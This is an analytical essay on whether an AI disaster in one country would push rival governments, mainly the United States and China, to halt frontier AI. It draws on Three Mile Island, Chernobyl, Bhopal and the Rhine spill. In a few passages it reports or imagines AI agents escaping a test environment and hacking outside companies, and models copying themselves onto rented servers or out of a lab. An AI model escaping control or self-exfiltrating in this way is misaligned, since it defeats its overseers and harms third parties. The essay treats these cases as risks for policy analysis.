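# Would an AI disaster in one country lead rival governments to halt?

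## What the question asks and what would count as a halt

Many AI researchers, company executives and policy writers expect governments to restrain the most powerful AI systems only after one causes a disaster. They often call such a disaster a "Chernobyl moment", after the nuclear reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compared the accident with the AI competition between the United States and China, and warned that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before.

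The bluntest version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell told a summit in New Delhi in early 2026 that the head of a leading AI company thought the outlook so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes Russell as saying that the executive expects no effective intervention before such a disaster, and thinks that if governments stay out even then, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe will follow. This account is second-hand, and Russell does not name the executive. The executive also predicts only regulation, which falls well short of a halt.

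Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, places some hope in the same effect. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, reports that Hinton expects an AI-powered attack on an energy system within about a year, knocking out power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period. Hinton thinks the world could recover and that the shock would make leaders "sit up and take notice". Asked which leaders, he said those "other than Trump", which excludes the president of one of the two countries that matter most here. Open Forum's commentary *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) predicts that such a disaster will teach people, belatedly, that they should have drawn up shared rules.

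Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, written in early 2025, warns that one large AI disaster in the United States could turn the public against the technology, bring on heavy regulation and let China leap ahead. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites a report in *The Economist* that company heads also worry about a backlash, for commercial reasons. It also cites the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who thinks AI could be abandoned as airships were after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

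Hinton and Just Security differ in their judgements and also in their predictions of how governments would respond to a disaster in a rival country. Hinton pictures many leaders recognising the danger at the same time, while Just Security describes one country slowing down as its competitor carries on.

### Who the rivals are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese, so the United States and China are the chief rivals. The stricken country is the one where a disaster happens, and a rival government is one that competes with it for the lead in the same technology. Most foreign governments are not rivals in this sense. A country with no frontier developers could ban frontier development right after a disaster and lose very little, so its reaction would be poor evidence of what Washington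 or Beijing would do.

Each rival government fears stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma between two competitors. Pressing on wins the lead if the other slows down and avoids defeat if the other presses on, so it is the better choice for each, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. In *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Forster reports Russell's view that company heads are already in this position. Russell believes that each of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because investors would fire them.

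Between countries the stakes are military as well as commercial. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. Beijing worries that a Chinese halt would let the gap widen again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a long joint halt, concedes that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough to agree to one. A year later, in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concluded from the two presidents' September meeting that neither side intends to slow down.

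Some people reject the reasoning itself. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that the possibility of China getting there first is not a convincing reason for a safety-minded company to continue. But what governments would do depends less on whether the fear is sound than on whether the people in charge hold it.

### Four responses, and some measures that resemble a halt

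A rival government can respond to a disaster in the stricken country in four ways.

- It can halt, which means stopping a line of development on its own territory with no date set for resuming.
- It can review and resume: suspend or inspect, change some rules, then go on.
- It can disown the disaster, explaining it in a way that carries no lesson for its own technology. The word is the sociologist John Downer's.
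- It can exploit the disaster, using the stricken country's trouble to gain ground.

In practice, governments mix these responses. A ministry can blame foreign incompetence in public while its own inspectors quietly check for the same defect. Whether a government has halted depends on what happened to the development work, whatever its ministers said about it.

People who predict that a disaster will bring "action" often conflate several measures that let development continue. The closest of these to a halt is a suspension, a temporary stop, usually of new approvals, that ends automatically when a review is finished. The two can look identical for the first few months, but a halt lasts until somebody decides to lift it, so it need not be permanent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the technical means for a coordinated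 halt and recommends designing it to be reversible once safety is assured.

New safety rules are further from a halt. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that sets up a voluntary review, giving the government 30 days to examine frontier models before developers release them. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the review's modest scope to fear of losing the race with China. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how authorities might interrupt AI systems already in use, notes that the order does not say who may halt a deployment and expressly does not authorise compulsory advance clearance. The study also records that OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. The delay interrupted one product's release but not a line of development.

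*The Law of Stop* also distinguishes stopping from pacing, which means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked for pacing in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. A company's pause is not a government halt either, but it shows that developers can stop a training run quickly if they want to.

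Governments may also agree to notify each other of accidents. After Chernobyl, they adopted a treaty obliging them to report nuclear accidents that might reach other countries, and the United States and China have now taken a smaller step of the same kind for AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel between the two countries for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit that produced the channel ended without a formal AI agreement. Ahead of the next presidential meeting, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing models while still competing for supremacy.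 According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A rival government could learn of a disaster sooner through a channel of this kind, but it would have no duty to act on the information.

If all of these count as success, we can predict with near certainty that a disaster will bring action. The question here is whether a rival government would halt, which is harder to predict.

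### The argument in five premises

Those who expect a halt usually have in mind a warning shot, meaning a harmful event, short of global catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger to come. An event that kills many people is not a warning shot if it gives observers no reason to expect worse. For a warning shot in one country to lead a rival government to halt, five things must be true of that government.

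1. It learns what happened and believes the account. The stricken government may hide the facts, and a rival may suspect that an "accident" was really sabotage or a weapons test.
2. It blames the technology and not the operator. A careless company or a criminal user gives officials an explanation that leaves the technology itself in the clear.
3. It judges that its own systems share the fault. Officials can accept that a foreign model was dangerous by design and still believe that their own developers build differently.
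4. It judges stopping better than continuing, given what the stricken country will do. If the stricken country stops, going on may win the race. If it doesn't, stopping may lose it.
5. It can trust that others will stop too. That covers third countries and secret projects as well as the stricken country, and it usually requires some means of checking.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises fails, so a person can find every step likely and still be wrong to expect the conclusion. Suppose an observer gives each premise an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the five.

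The response to expect also depends on where the argument fails. A government that blames the foreign operator, or thinks its own systems are sound, will probably disown the disaster. One that accepts the danger but sees a chance to take the lead has a motive to exploit the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race, challenges the judgement that stopping is better than continuing. It finds that when the winner takes nearly everything, a warning shot by itself does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first.

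A government can also accept the danger, prefer a joint stop, and still be unable to trust its rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a frontier AI system breaks out of its security measures in the late 2020s and copies itself onto rented servers. Governments recognise the event as a warning shot and would ideally stop development entirely, but the US and China each worry that the other will race on. They agree to limit the size of new training runs, and the scenario leaves open whether the limit slows development or stops it. Although the scenario assumes that governments are alarmed, the outcome still depends on what the two can agree on and check.

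Voters, courts and local councils can also force a halt on a government that would rather continue, and they need not settle what a rival will do or whether anyone can trust it. Public support for nuclear power in the United States fell steeply after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, and Just Security notes that by 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of it. Local opposition is already slowing AI construction without any disaster. García Herrero reports that it blocked or delayed some 75 American data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Domestic pressure does not depend on the fourth and fifth premises, but it still depends on the first three, because a public has to hear of a foreign disaster and believe that the same thing could happen at home. It also works unevenly across countries, since Chinese citizens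 have fewer ways to force their government to act.

### What past disasters can tell

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so evidence about how foreign governments would react has to come from other technologies, usually nuclear power. Just Security cites statistical work in which Three Mile Island is associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. But these figures pool all countries, and most countries that build or cancel a nuclear plant are not competing with a rival for the lead in reactors. An association also cannot separate the effect of an accident from other changes in the same years, such as changes in costs.

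Only a handful of disasters in modern technology were both serious enough to alarm foreign governments and well enough documented to show what those governments did next. With so few cases, one unusual country or leader can change the pattern.

The largest difference is what a government gives up by stopping. No earlier technology promised so large a lead to whoever got there first. A country that cancelled a reactor could burn coal or gas instead, and no government in 1937 thought that abandoning passenger airships would leave it at a rival's mercy. With frontier AI, as Barnett and colleagues note, systems able to automate AI research could set off a feedback loop in which each advance speeds the next, so a government that stops for a year might fall behind by much more than a year's work. A disaster could also come too late, when governments are willing to stop but no longer can. *The Closing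 Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments that wait may lose the ability to restrain AI at all, as hardware spreads and algorithms improve.

On these points the historical record probably makes a halt look easier than it would be, but on another it may make a halt look harder. Gardels reports a conversation in which Russell describes AI company heads who put the chance of human extinction from their own product at between 10 and 50 percent. The companies that built reactors in the 1980s gave governments no such reason to stop.

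## Harm that crosses borders and harm that stays at home

A simple theory is that governments react to a foreign disaster when the damage reaches them. If so, their reaction to an AI disaster would depend on whether it caused transboundary harm, which physically reaches other countries, or contained harm, which falls almost wholly on the country where it began. Two reactor accidents seem to support the theory. Three Mile Island released almost no radiation, and no treaty followed. Seven years later, Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and governments adopted two treaties within five months. But the accidents differed in other ways too, and neither led the rival superpower to give up nuclear power.

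### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979 released no significant radiation beyond the containment structure and physically injured nobody, according to Fischer's history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and writes safety standards for it. The US government kept other governments informed. According to the US National Archives' *International Aspects of the Three Mile Island Incident I* (2018), near the end of April the State Department sent all its embassies a summary to use in answering questions.

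Most foreign governments wanted to look before they did anything else. The reaction in most countries was muted, writes Langbart, in *International Aspects of the Three Mile Island Incident II*, although the authorities in Bermuda did ask whether fallout could reach the island if the worst happened. By early July, 17 governments had sent delegations to the United States. That count comes from Shea (1979), in *Reports Generated and Actions Initiated by Other Countries*, a summary for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also lists what some of them did at home:

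- Canada's regulator asked plant operators for design reviews on April 6. By May 23 it had announced that there were grounds for confidence in all Canadian plants.
- France's safety authorities set up a task force and sent the national utility a list of demands, most of them due within a month.
- Japan shut down Ohi-1, its only running reactor of the same general type, and let it restart two months later.
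- Sweden refused to let one reactor, already down with leaking steam generators, restart until its operator had made a list of changes.
- The Philippines suspended construction of a nuclear plant and threatened to cancel its contract with the American supplier, Westinghouse.

Britain's electricity board, which hoped to build a reactor of this type, told the Americans it felt reassured that the accident had exposed no fundamental weakness in the design.

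All of these governments were reviewing or suspending, and none had halted. The Philippines, which went furthest, was buying reactors and had no lead in the technology to lose. The Soviet Union, America's actual rival, does not appear among the governments that sent delegations. Fischer writes that the Soviet nuclear industry seemed to learn little from the accident and apparently never tried to apply the lessons. Fischer attributes this partly to the closed command economy, in which foreign experience counted only if the people giving the orders had understood and acted on it.

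People abroad heard about the Three Mile Island accident almost at once, but they drew different conclusions. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares polls in which 97 percent of the French and 82 percent of the Japanese knew of it. Opposition to nuclear power rose sizeably in Canada and Sweden, barely moved in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Sweden is an ocean away from Pennsylvania, so distance doesn't explain the pattern. Swedish parties had already been fighting over nuclear power for years, and the American embassy in Stockholm called the accident "political dynamite". But the effect was limited even in Sweden, whose 1980 referendum encouraged supporters of nuclear power elsewhere in Europe, according to Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe*.

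After the accident, the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, wanted two binding treaties, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. The agency's Board of Governors, which represents member governments, turned both down and decided that clear guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety. The Board did not ask for a group of experts to study mutual assistance until February 1982, and the resulting *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) appeared almost five years after the accident.

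Governments did accept voluntary inspections. In 1982 the IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Teams, each made up of five or six foreign experts and two or three IAEA staff. At a government's invitation, a team spends about three weeks at a plant examining how the staff run it, then sends recommendations, which the government is free to ignore. South Korea received the first team in 1983.

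### Chernobyl and the two conventions

The Chernobyl accident began with a safety test. A reactor needs electricity for its pumps and instruments even while shutting down, and the operators of Unit 4 wanted to know whether a turbine could supply enough as it slowed down, until the diesel generators started. To keep the reactor running at low power, they pulled out most of the control rods and switched off several safety systems, in breach of their own rules. In the early hours of April 26, 1986, the power began to surge. The operators dropped the rods back in to stop the chain reaction, but a fault in the rods' design probably made the surge worse. Within seconds, output reached an estimated hundred times its normal level. A steam explosion lifted the reactor's 1,000-tonne cover, a second explosion followed, and the graphite in the core caught fire.

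Soviet engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at another plant three years earlier. Hinderstein (2026) points out in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* that the authorities had also kept the operators from learning that the reactor was unstable at low power.

The Soviet government at first told other countries nothing. On April 28, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected abnormally high radiation that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government admitted there had been an accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. Fallout landed in more than twenty countries. Its medical effect outside the Soviet Union was small. A United Nations scientific committee calculated that the average person in the worst-affected region of Europe would receive 1.2 millisieverts of radiation over 70 years, about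 half of what natural sources deliver in one year. But the fallout was on fields and in milk, and governments had to decide what people could safely eat. They set such different limits that one country could reject strawberries that its neighbour allowed on sale.

The IAEA's members then adopted, in five months, treaties they had declined to adopt after Three Mile Island. The dates come from Fischer and the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which reproduces the draft treaties.

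| 1986–87 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early May | Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, goes to Moscow and sees the site from the air |
| May 21 | The Board decides to convene government experts to draft the agreements |
| July 21 to August 15 | Experts from 62 countries, the United States and the Soviet Union among them, agree both texts by consensus |
| Late August | Soviet experts explain the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna |
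| September 26 | The IAEA's General Conference adopts both conventions |
| October 27 | The notification convention enters into force |
| February 26, 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force |

Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes the guidelines that the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985 on mutual assistance and on reporting releases that cross borders. Governments had preferred guidelines to a treaty, but the drafters of a later treaty built on them.

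The notification convention applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, when the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that the release may physically affect, directly or through the IAEA, of the accident's nature, time and place. It must then give them the information they need to protect their people, such as the presumed cause, the make-up of the release, weather forecasts and monitoring results. For any other nuclear accident, governments "may" notify. An accident like Three Mile Island would probably fall under this optional clause, so a government could still lawfully choose not to notify other countries of one.

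Under the assistance convention, a country in a nuclear emergency may ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help, wherever the accident began. A country that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and give its answer, but it has no duty to send anyone. The requesting country directs the work in its own territory. Brazil made the first request, in 1987.

Neither convention stopped a reactor. They don't limit construction, set design standards or grant a right of inspection, and a party can leave the notification convention with a year's notice. The conference that adopted them also agreed by consensus that nuclear energy would "continue to be an important source of energy". The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification convention. Membership is probably this wide partly because joining requires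 little of a government.

Factors other than the fallout may also help explain all this. Chernobyl was a far deadlier accident, killing 30 people within about three months and forcing the evacuation of some 116,000. It was also the second big accident, so the proposal for two conventions was already on file. And the Soviet government had hidden it, whereas the Americans had briefed everyone who asked. A duty to notify addresses secrecy more than contamination. Tadeusz Wojcik, whose recollections Fischer cites, argued that the two-day delay proved guidelines were not enough. The effects of the fallout and the secrecy are hard to separate, because the fallout revealed the accident.

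### What exposure adds to the news

A comparison within one country avoids most of these difficulties. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) uses the uneven fall of radioactive caesium over Sweden as a natural experiment. All Swedes had the same government and could follow the same national news, but some municipalities received far more caesium than others, largely because of where it rained. Mehic compared ground contamination in each municipality with its vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, and adjusted for local attitudes to nuclear power before the accident.

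Voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens. Surveys of individuals also found that resistance to nuclear energy increased in the affected areas after the accident, and that the increase came from people who followed local media closely. Nobody can see or feel caesium at these levels, so residents had to learn about the contamination from others. Physical exposure seems to have mattered because it led local media to cover a foreign accident as local news.

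This is good evidence that damage on home soil has an effect beyond that of hearing about a disaster. But the study compares municipalities, so it misses any shift that Chernobyl caused equally in all of them and can't measure how far the disaster moved Sweden as a whole. It also measures votes, and gains for the Green Party fall far short of a government decision to halt.

### Bhopal and the Rhine

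The gas leak at Bhopal led to changes outside India even though almost none of the physical harm left the country, which suggests that governments don't act only on damage that reaches them. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in the city. The European Commission's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements* puts the deaths at more than 2,500, and other estimates are much higher.

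Foreign governments changed their rules anyway. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in response to concerns triggered by the Bhopal disaster, according to the EPA's *What is EPCRA?*. The act requires local committees to prepare plans for chemical emergencies. Companies must immediately report accidental releases and must declare the hazardous chemicals they keep on site, though they can withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret. The European Community amended its existing directive on major industrial accidents in 1987 and 1988, in light of Bhopal and a later fire in Switzerland.

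Reporting rules can change what companies do. In 1988 an official told The Christian Science Monitor that many European firms were keeping their stocks of dangerous chemicals below the reporting thresholds so that they had less to report (*Memories of industrial tragedies prompt new laws*). But the new laws did not end the use of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had killed so many people. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) deals with an American plant that was handling it decades later.

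Although the harm from Bhopal stayed in India, Americans also had domestic reasons to pay attention. Union Carbide was an American company, and its sister plant in West Virginia had a serious chemical release not long after Bhopal. It is therefore hard to say how much Bhopal alone would have changed American law.

Bhopal was not followed by swift conventions like those of 1986, but a far less deadly fire in Switzerland did lead to a treaty. In November 1986 a chemical warehouse near Basel burned, and the water used to fight the fire carried mercury and pesticides into the Rhine. The river ran red through France, Germany and the Netherlands, and the Rhine's alarm system started almost a full day late, according to UN Today. Half a million fish died, according to the European Commission. In 1992 the members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted a convention on industrial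 accidents with effects across borders, which now has 43 parties.

So governments wrote a treaty after fish died in the Rhine, which several countries share, while thousands of deaths inside India led other countries mainly to revise their own laws. This comparison supports the theory better than the two reactor accidents do, because here the less deadly disaster produced the treaty. But the Rhine countries had the advantage of being neighbours with institutions in common.

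### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

Governments sometimes sign treaties before any harm has crossed a border. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden made an agreement with the IAEA on mutual help in radiation accidents in 1963, 16 years before Three Mile Island. In 1979 governments adopted a convention on protecting nuclear material in international transport, which came out of a review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty rather than a disaster. But these agreements, like the ones that followed Chernobyl and the Rhine spill, deal with dangers that could cross a border. Agreements that bind governments over dangers that couldn't cross a border are much harder to find.

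There is also too little evidence to say that cross-border harm is enough by itself to make governments reach an agreement. Chernobyl and the Rhine spill both led to treaties, but in both cases an existing organisation could bring the governments together. The industrial accidents convention also took six years to write and another eight to enter into force.

Governments can adopt domestic rules without first being harmed by a disaster abroad. Canada and France reviewed their reactors after the accident in Pennsylvania, though no fallout reached them, and Congress acted after a gas leak on the other side of the world. They needed a reason to think that something similar could happen at home.

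Halts are rarer than either. Fallout was clearly not enough to cause one. France received some and kept expanding its nuclear power, while Italy closed its plants after a referendum. Russia and Ukraine, where the contamination was among the worst, also kept building, though more slowly. It is harder to say whether a foreign government would halt without any damage of its own. The closest case here is the Philippine suspension, though that was a stop pending an inquiry.

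Damage that crosses a border makes a disaster hard to hide. The Soviet government could no longer keep Chernobyl secret once radiation reached the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Cross-border damage also gives voters a grievance, as the Swedish results suggest. But fallout in a rival country does not show that the rival's own reactors have the same fault, and it does not assure the rival that others will stop if it stops.

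### Which AI disasters would cross borders

Some AI disasters would spread to other countries without anyone there choosing to let them in. Malware that copies itself can infect any connected machine that has the weakness it exploits. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which its makers had aimed at Ukraine, also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk. A pathogen designed with an AI system's help would travel with its carriers, even between countries that share no technology. If AI trading systems set off a market crash, the losses would spread through banks and investors with holdings in several countries, though capital controls like China's would reduce the losses that spread.

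Other AI disasters would harm only the country where they began. A failed AI controller could black out one country's power grid or cause a deadly leak at a chemical plant, and people abroad would know of it only from the news. A military AI system could kill its own side's soldiers in an exercise. The blackout that Hinton predicts could affect one country or several, depending on whether the attack spread beyond the first grid.

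An AI disaster whose harm stayed in one country could still reveal a danger in others, much as Bhopal did for West Virginia. If an open-weight model were at fault, companies in many countries might already be running copies of it, and their governments would have a direct reason to inspect and perhaps ban that model. A rival government would have a weaker reason to stop its own developers, who train different models and can claim to do it better.

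The most important accidents for a rival to hear about might do no harm abroad. Suppose a developer catches a new model trying to copy itself out of the laboratory and stops it. If the United States and China copied the nuclear notification convention, they would have to warn each other about escaping malware, but reporting the caught model would be optional. The developer's government would also have a motive to keep the incident secret, since a competitor would learn from the report what the developer's newest system can do and where its safeguards are weak.

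## Which governments slowed nuclear building after Chernobyl, and why

The 1986 conventions left governments free to keep building reactors, but many countries built far fewer. The number of operating reactors worldwide rose steeply from 1960 to 1985 and then almost levelled off, mainly because growth slowed in democracies. If Chernobyl caused the slowdown, domestic pressure can stop a technology after a foreign disaster without an agreement between governments.

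In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a draft marked preliminary, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue that Chernobyl caused much of the slowdown in nuclear building. In their view, the coal, oil and gas industries and the miners' unions used the accident against nuclear power, a competitor they had long opposed.

### Thirty-four countries before and after

The draft covers the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. It counts 15 of them as democracies, including the United States, France, Britain, Japan and Italy, because they scored at least 8 out of 10 on a standard democracy scale in 1985. The other 19 include China, South Korea and several states that were then part of the Soviet Union. In 1985 the democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

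The outcome is the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors, counting both startups and closures. The regression compares each country's average yearly change after Chernobyl with its own average before, so lasting differences between, say, Finland and the United States cannot produce the result. A second version also adjusts for income per person, since richer countries can afford more reactors. A third measures each country's departure from its own long-run trend.

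| Estimated change in yearly growth after Chernobyl, in reactors per country | No controls | Adjusted for income | Adjusted for country trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Without controls, reactor growth fell only in the democracies. With either control, it fell in both groups, though by far more reactors in the democracies. The controls make the estimated falls larger because a country that was growing richer would be expected to build more after 1986 than before. A fall of 1.19 means that growth was 1.19 below the expected level, not that 1.19 plants were cancelled.

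The gap between the groups is also less meaningful than it looks, because the democracies had much larger fleets, averaging about 20 reactors in 1985 compared with fewer than four in the other countries. With controls, the yearly shortfall is 5 or 6 percent of the 1985 fleet in the democracies and about 8 percent in the other countries. The democracies slowed more in proportion to their fleets only in the analysis without controls.

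A bigger weakness is that every country heard about Chernobyl, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. With this method, the estimated effect of the accident also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the following decades, including cheaper natural gas and the Fukushima accident of 2011.

### An opening for existing opponents

Makarin and colleagues have more direct evidence that fossil-fuel companies made use of the accident. They matched the companies' campaign donations to votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014, following the same members over time. Members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money, but only after Chernobyl. The change came in close votes, where the money could matter most.

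Donations from fossil-fuel companies also rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other companies in the 1986 election cycle. This figure is shaky because it depends heavily on how the analysis treats companies that gave nothing. Among companies that did give, the data show no clear rise. Oil prices had also collapsed early in 1986, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek support in Congress.

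Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before Chernobyl published more anti-nuclear articles in the months after it. The fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising, so editors may have been trying to please existing advertisers.

In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners, whose year-long strike it had defeated in 1985. Miners' unions sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, those members each made about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, compared with an average of one every four years for all members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The members sponsored by miners' unions also didn't start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so general worry about public safety probably doesn't explain their speeches.

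Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions, and despite the speeches, British ministers approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987, less than a year after Chernobyl. They dropped plans for three more in 1989, when preparations to privatise the electricity industry exposed how much nuclear power cost.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), called the lobbying results unsurprising and "just how democracy works". A foreign disaster can affect policy through this kind of ordinary politics. The coal industry had lobbied against nuclear power since the 1950s, and Chernobyl gave it a better argument.

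American states could also obstruct a plant. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire was finished in 1986 after a decade of protests. That September, the governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis, cited Chernobyl in refusing to submit the required evacuation plans for nearby Massachusetts towns. He had no power over federal nuclear policy, but his refusal helped delay the reactor, which did not begin commercial operation until 1990.

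### Decisions older than the accident

A reactor takes years to build, often more than a decade in the United States, so the number that start up in a given year depends mostly on decisions made much earlier. American utilities ordered no reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s, and eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. The American fleet would therefore have stopped growing around the end of the 1980s even without Chernobyl. About twenty American reactors ordered long before the accident came online in the years after it, although Makarin and colleagues describe the fleet's growth as stopping after Chernobyl.

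The same delay may explain why sources disagree about Three Mile Island. Marginal Revolution describes that accident's effect on construction as surprisingly small, whereas the statistical work that Just Security cites associates it with a steep decline. Marginal Revolution uses the number of operating reactors, which kept rising in the early 1980s as utilities finished old projects. If Three Mile Island discouraged new projects, the effect on operating reactors would have appeared only years later, and a before-and-after comparison centred on 1986 would attribute it to Chernobyl.

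Delays to unfinished plants could still slow nuclear building quickly, because regulators could impose new requirements on a half-built reactor and the extra cost could lead investors to abandon it. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was also larger in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves, as one would expect if energy companies were behind it.

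The comparison with other political systems also has problems. Russia, Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia count as "other countries", and their economies collapsed after 1990, which would have cut reactor building even without an accident. South Korea counts as undemocratic because of its 1985 score, but it held free presidential elections from 1987 and kept building. China had no operating reactor in 1985 and later built dozens.

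Countries may also differ in whether they want reactors to begin with. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, found that countries considering their first nuclear plants tend to have little democratic freedom and weak opposition. That fits the idea that organised opponents matter, but it does not show whether a disaster makes them stronger.

Chernobyl probably hastened a decline in nuclear building that had already begun in some democracies, but nobody has convincingly measured by how much. Opponents found it easier to prevent new plants than to close old ones, and the decline left existing plants in use. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies came to rely on older reactors, some of which ran past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents.

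### Italy's referendum

Italy is the clearest case of a country stopping nuclear building after Chernobyl, and it closed its old plants as well. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, Italy's parliament had adopted an energy plan calling for more nuclear capacity in March 1986, one month before the accident.

Italy's 1975 energy plan called for 20,000 megawatts of new nuclear capacity at ten sites by 1985, but even before Chernobyl, local authorities and environmental groups had made sites hard to find, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014). After the accident, campaigners quickly collected more than 500,000 signatures for a referendum, which the Constitutional Court allowed in January 1987. The Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks* lists environmental associations, the Greens and the Communist youth organisation among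 the organisers. A national energy conference that year generally favoured continuing the nuclear programme, but it could not call off the vote.

Italian referendums of this kind can only repeal existing laws, so the ballot never asked whether Italy should give up nuclear power. WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, lists the three questions and the share of voters in favour of each repeal:

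- 80.6 percent voted to end a ministerial committee's power to choose sites for nuclear plants when regional governments had failed to do so.
- 79.7 percent voted to end payments to municipalities that accepted nuclear or coal plants.
- 71.8 percent voted to stop the state electricity company, Enel, from taking part in nuclear projects abroad.

About 65 percent of Italy's electorate voted in the nuclear referendums of November 8 and 9, 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the president then had 120 days to abolish the laws. None of the three repeals required anyone to close a reactor.

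The government went further than the ballot, which was meant to stop nuclear development for only five years, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organisation. In December it closed the Latina plant and stopped work on a new reactor at Trino. It later decided to turn the almost finished nuclear plant at Montalto di Castro into a conventional power station, and in 1990 it ordered the last two operating reactors to shut down permanently. Italians voted against nuclear power again in 2011, and World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* described Italy as the only country to have rejected it twice and closed its plants. Sweden and the Netherlands had also planned to phase out nuclear power but had changed course.

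Italy fits the theory of domestic pressure well but the fossil-fuel explanation poorly. It had few energy resources of its own, and the campaign came from environmentalists and left-wing parties. They had a legal procedure that let them bypass a parliament that disagreed with them.

Italy also gave up little by stopping. It had no lead in reactors to lose, and it could import electricity from its neighbours, including France, which generated most of its own from nuclear power.

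### Building on in France and the Soviet Union

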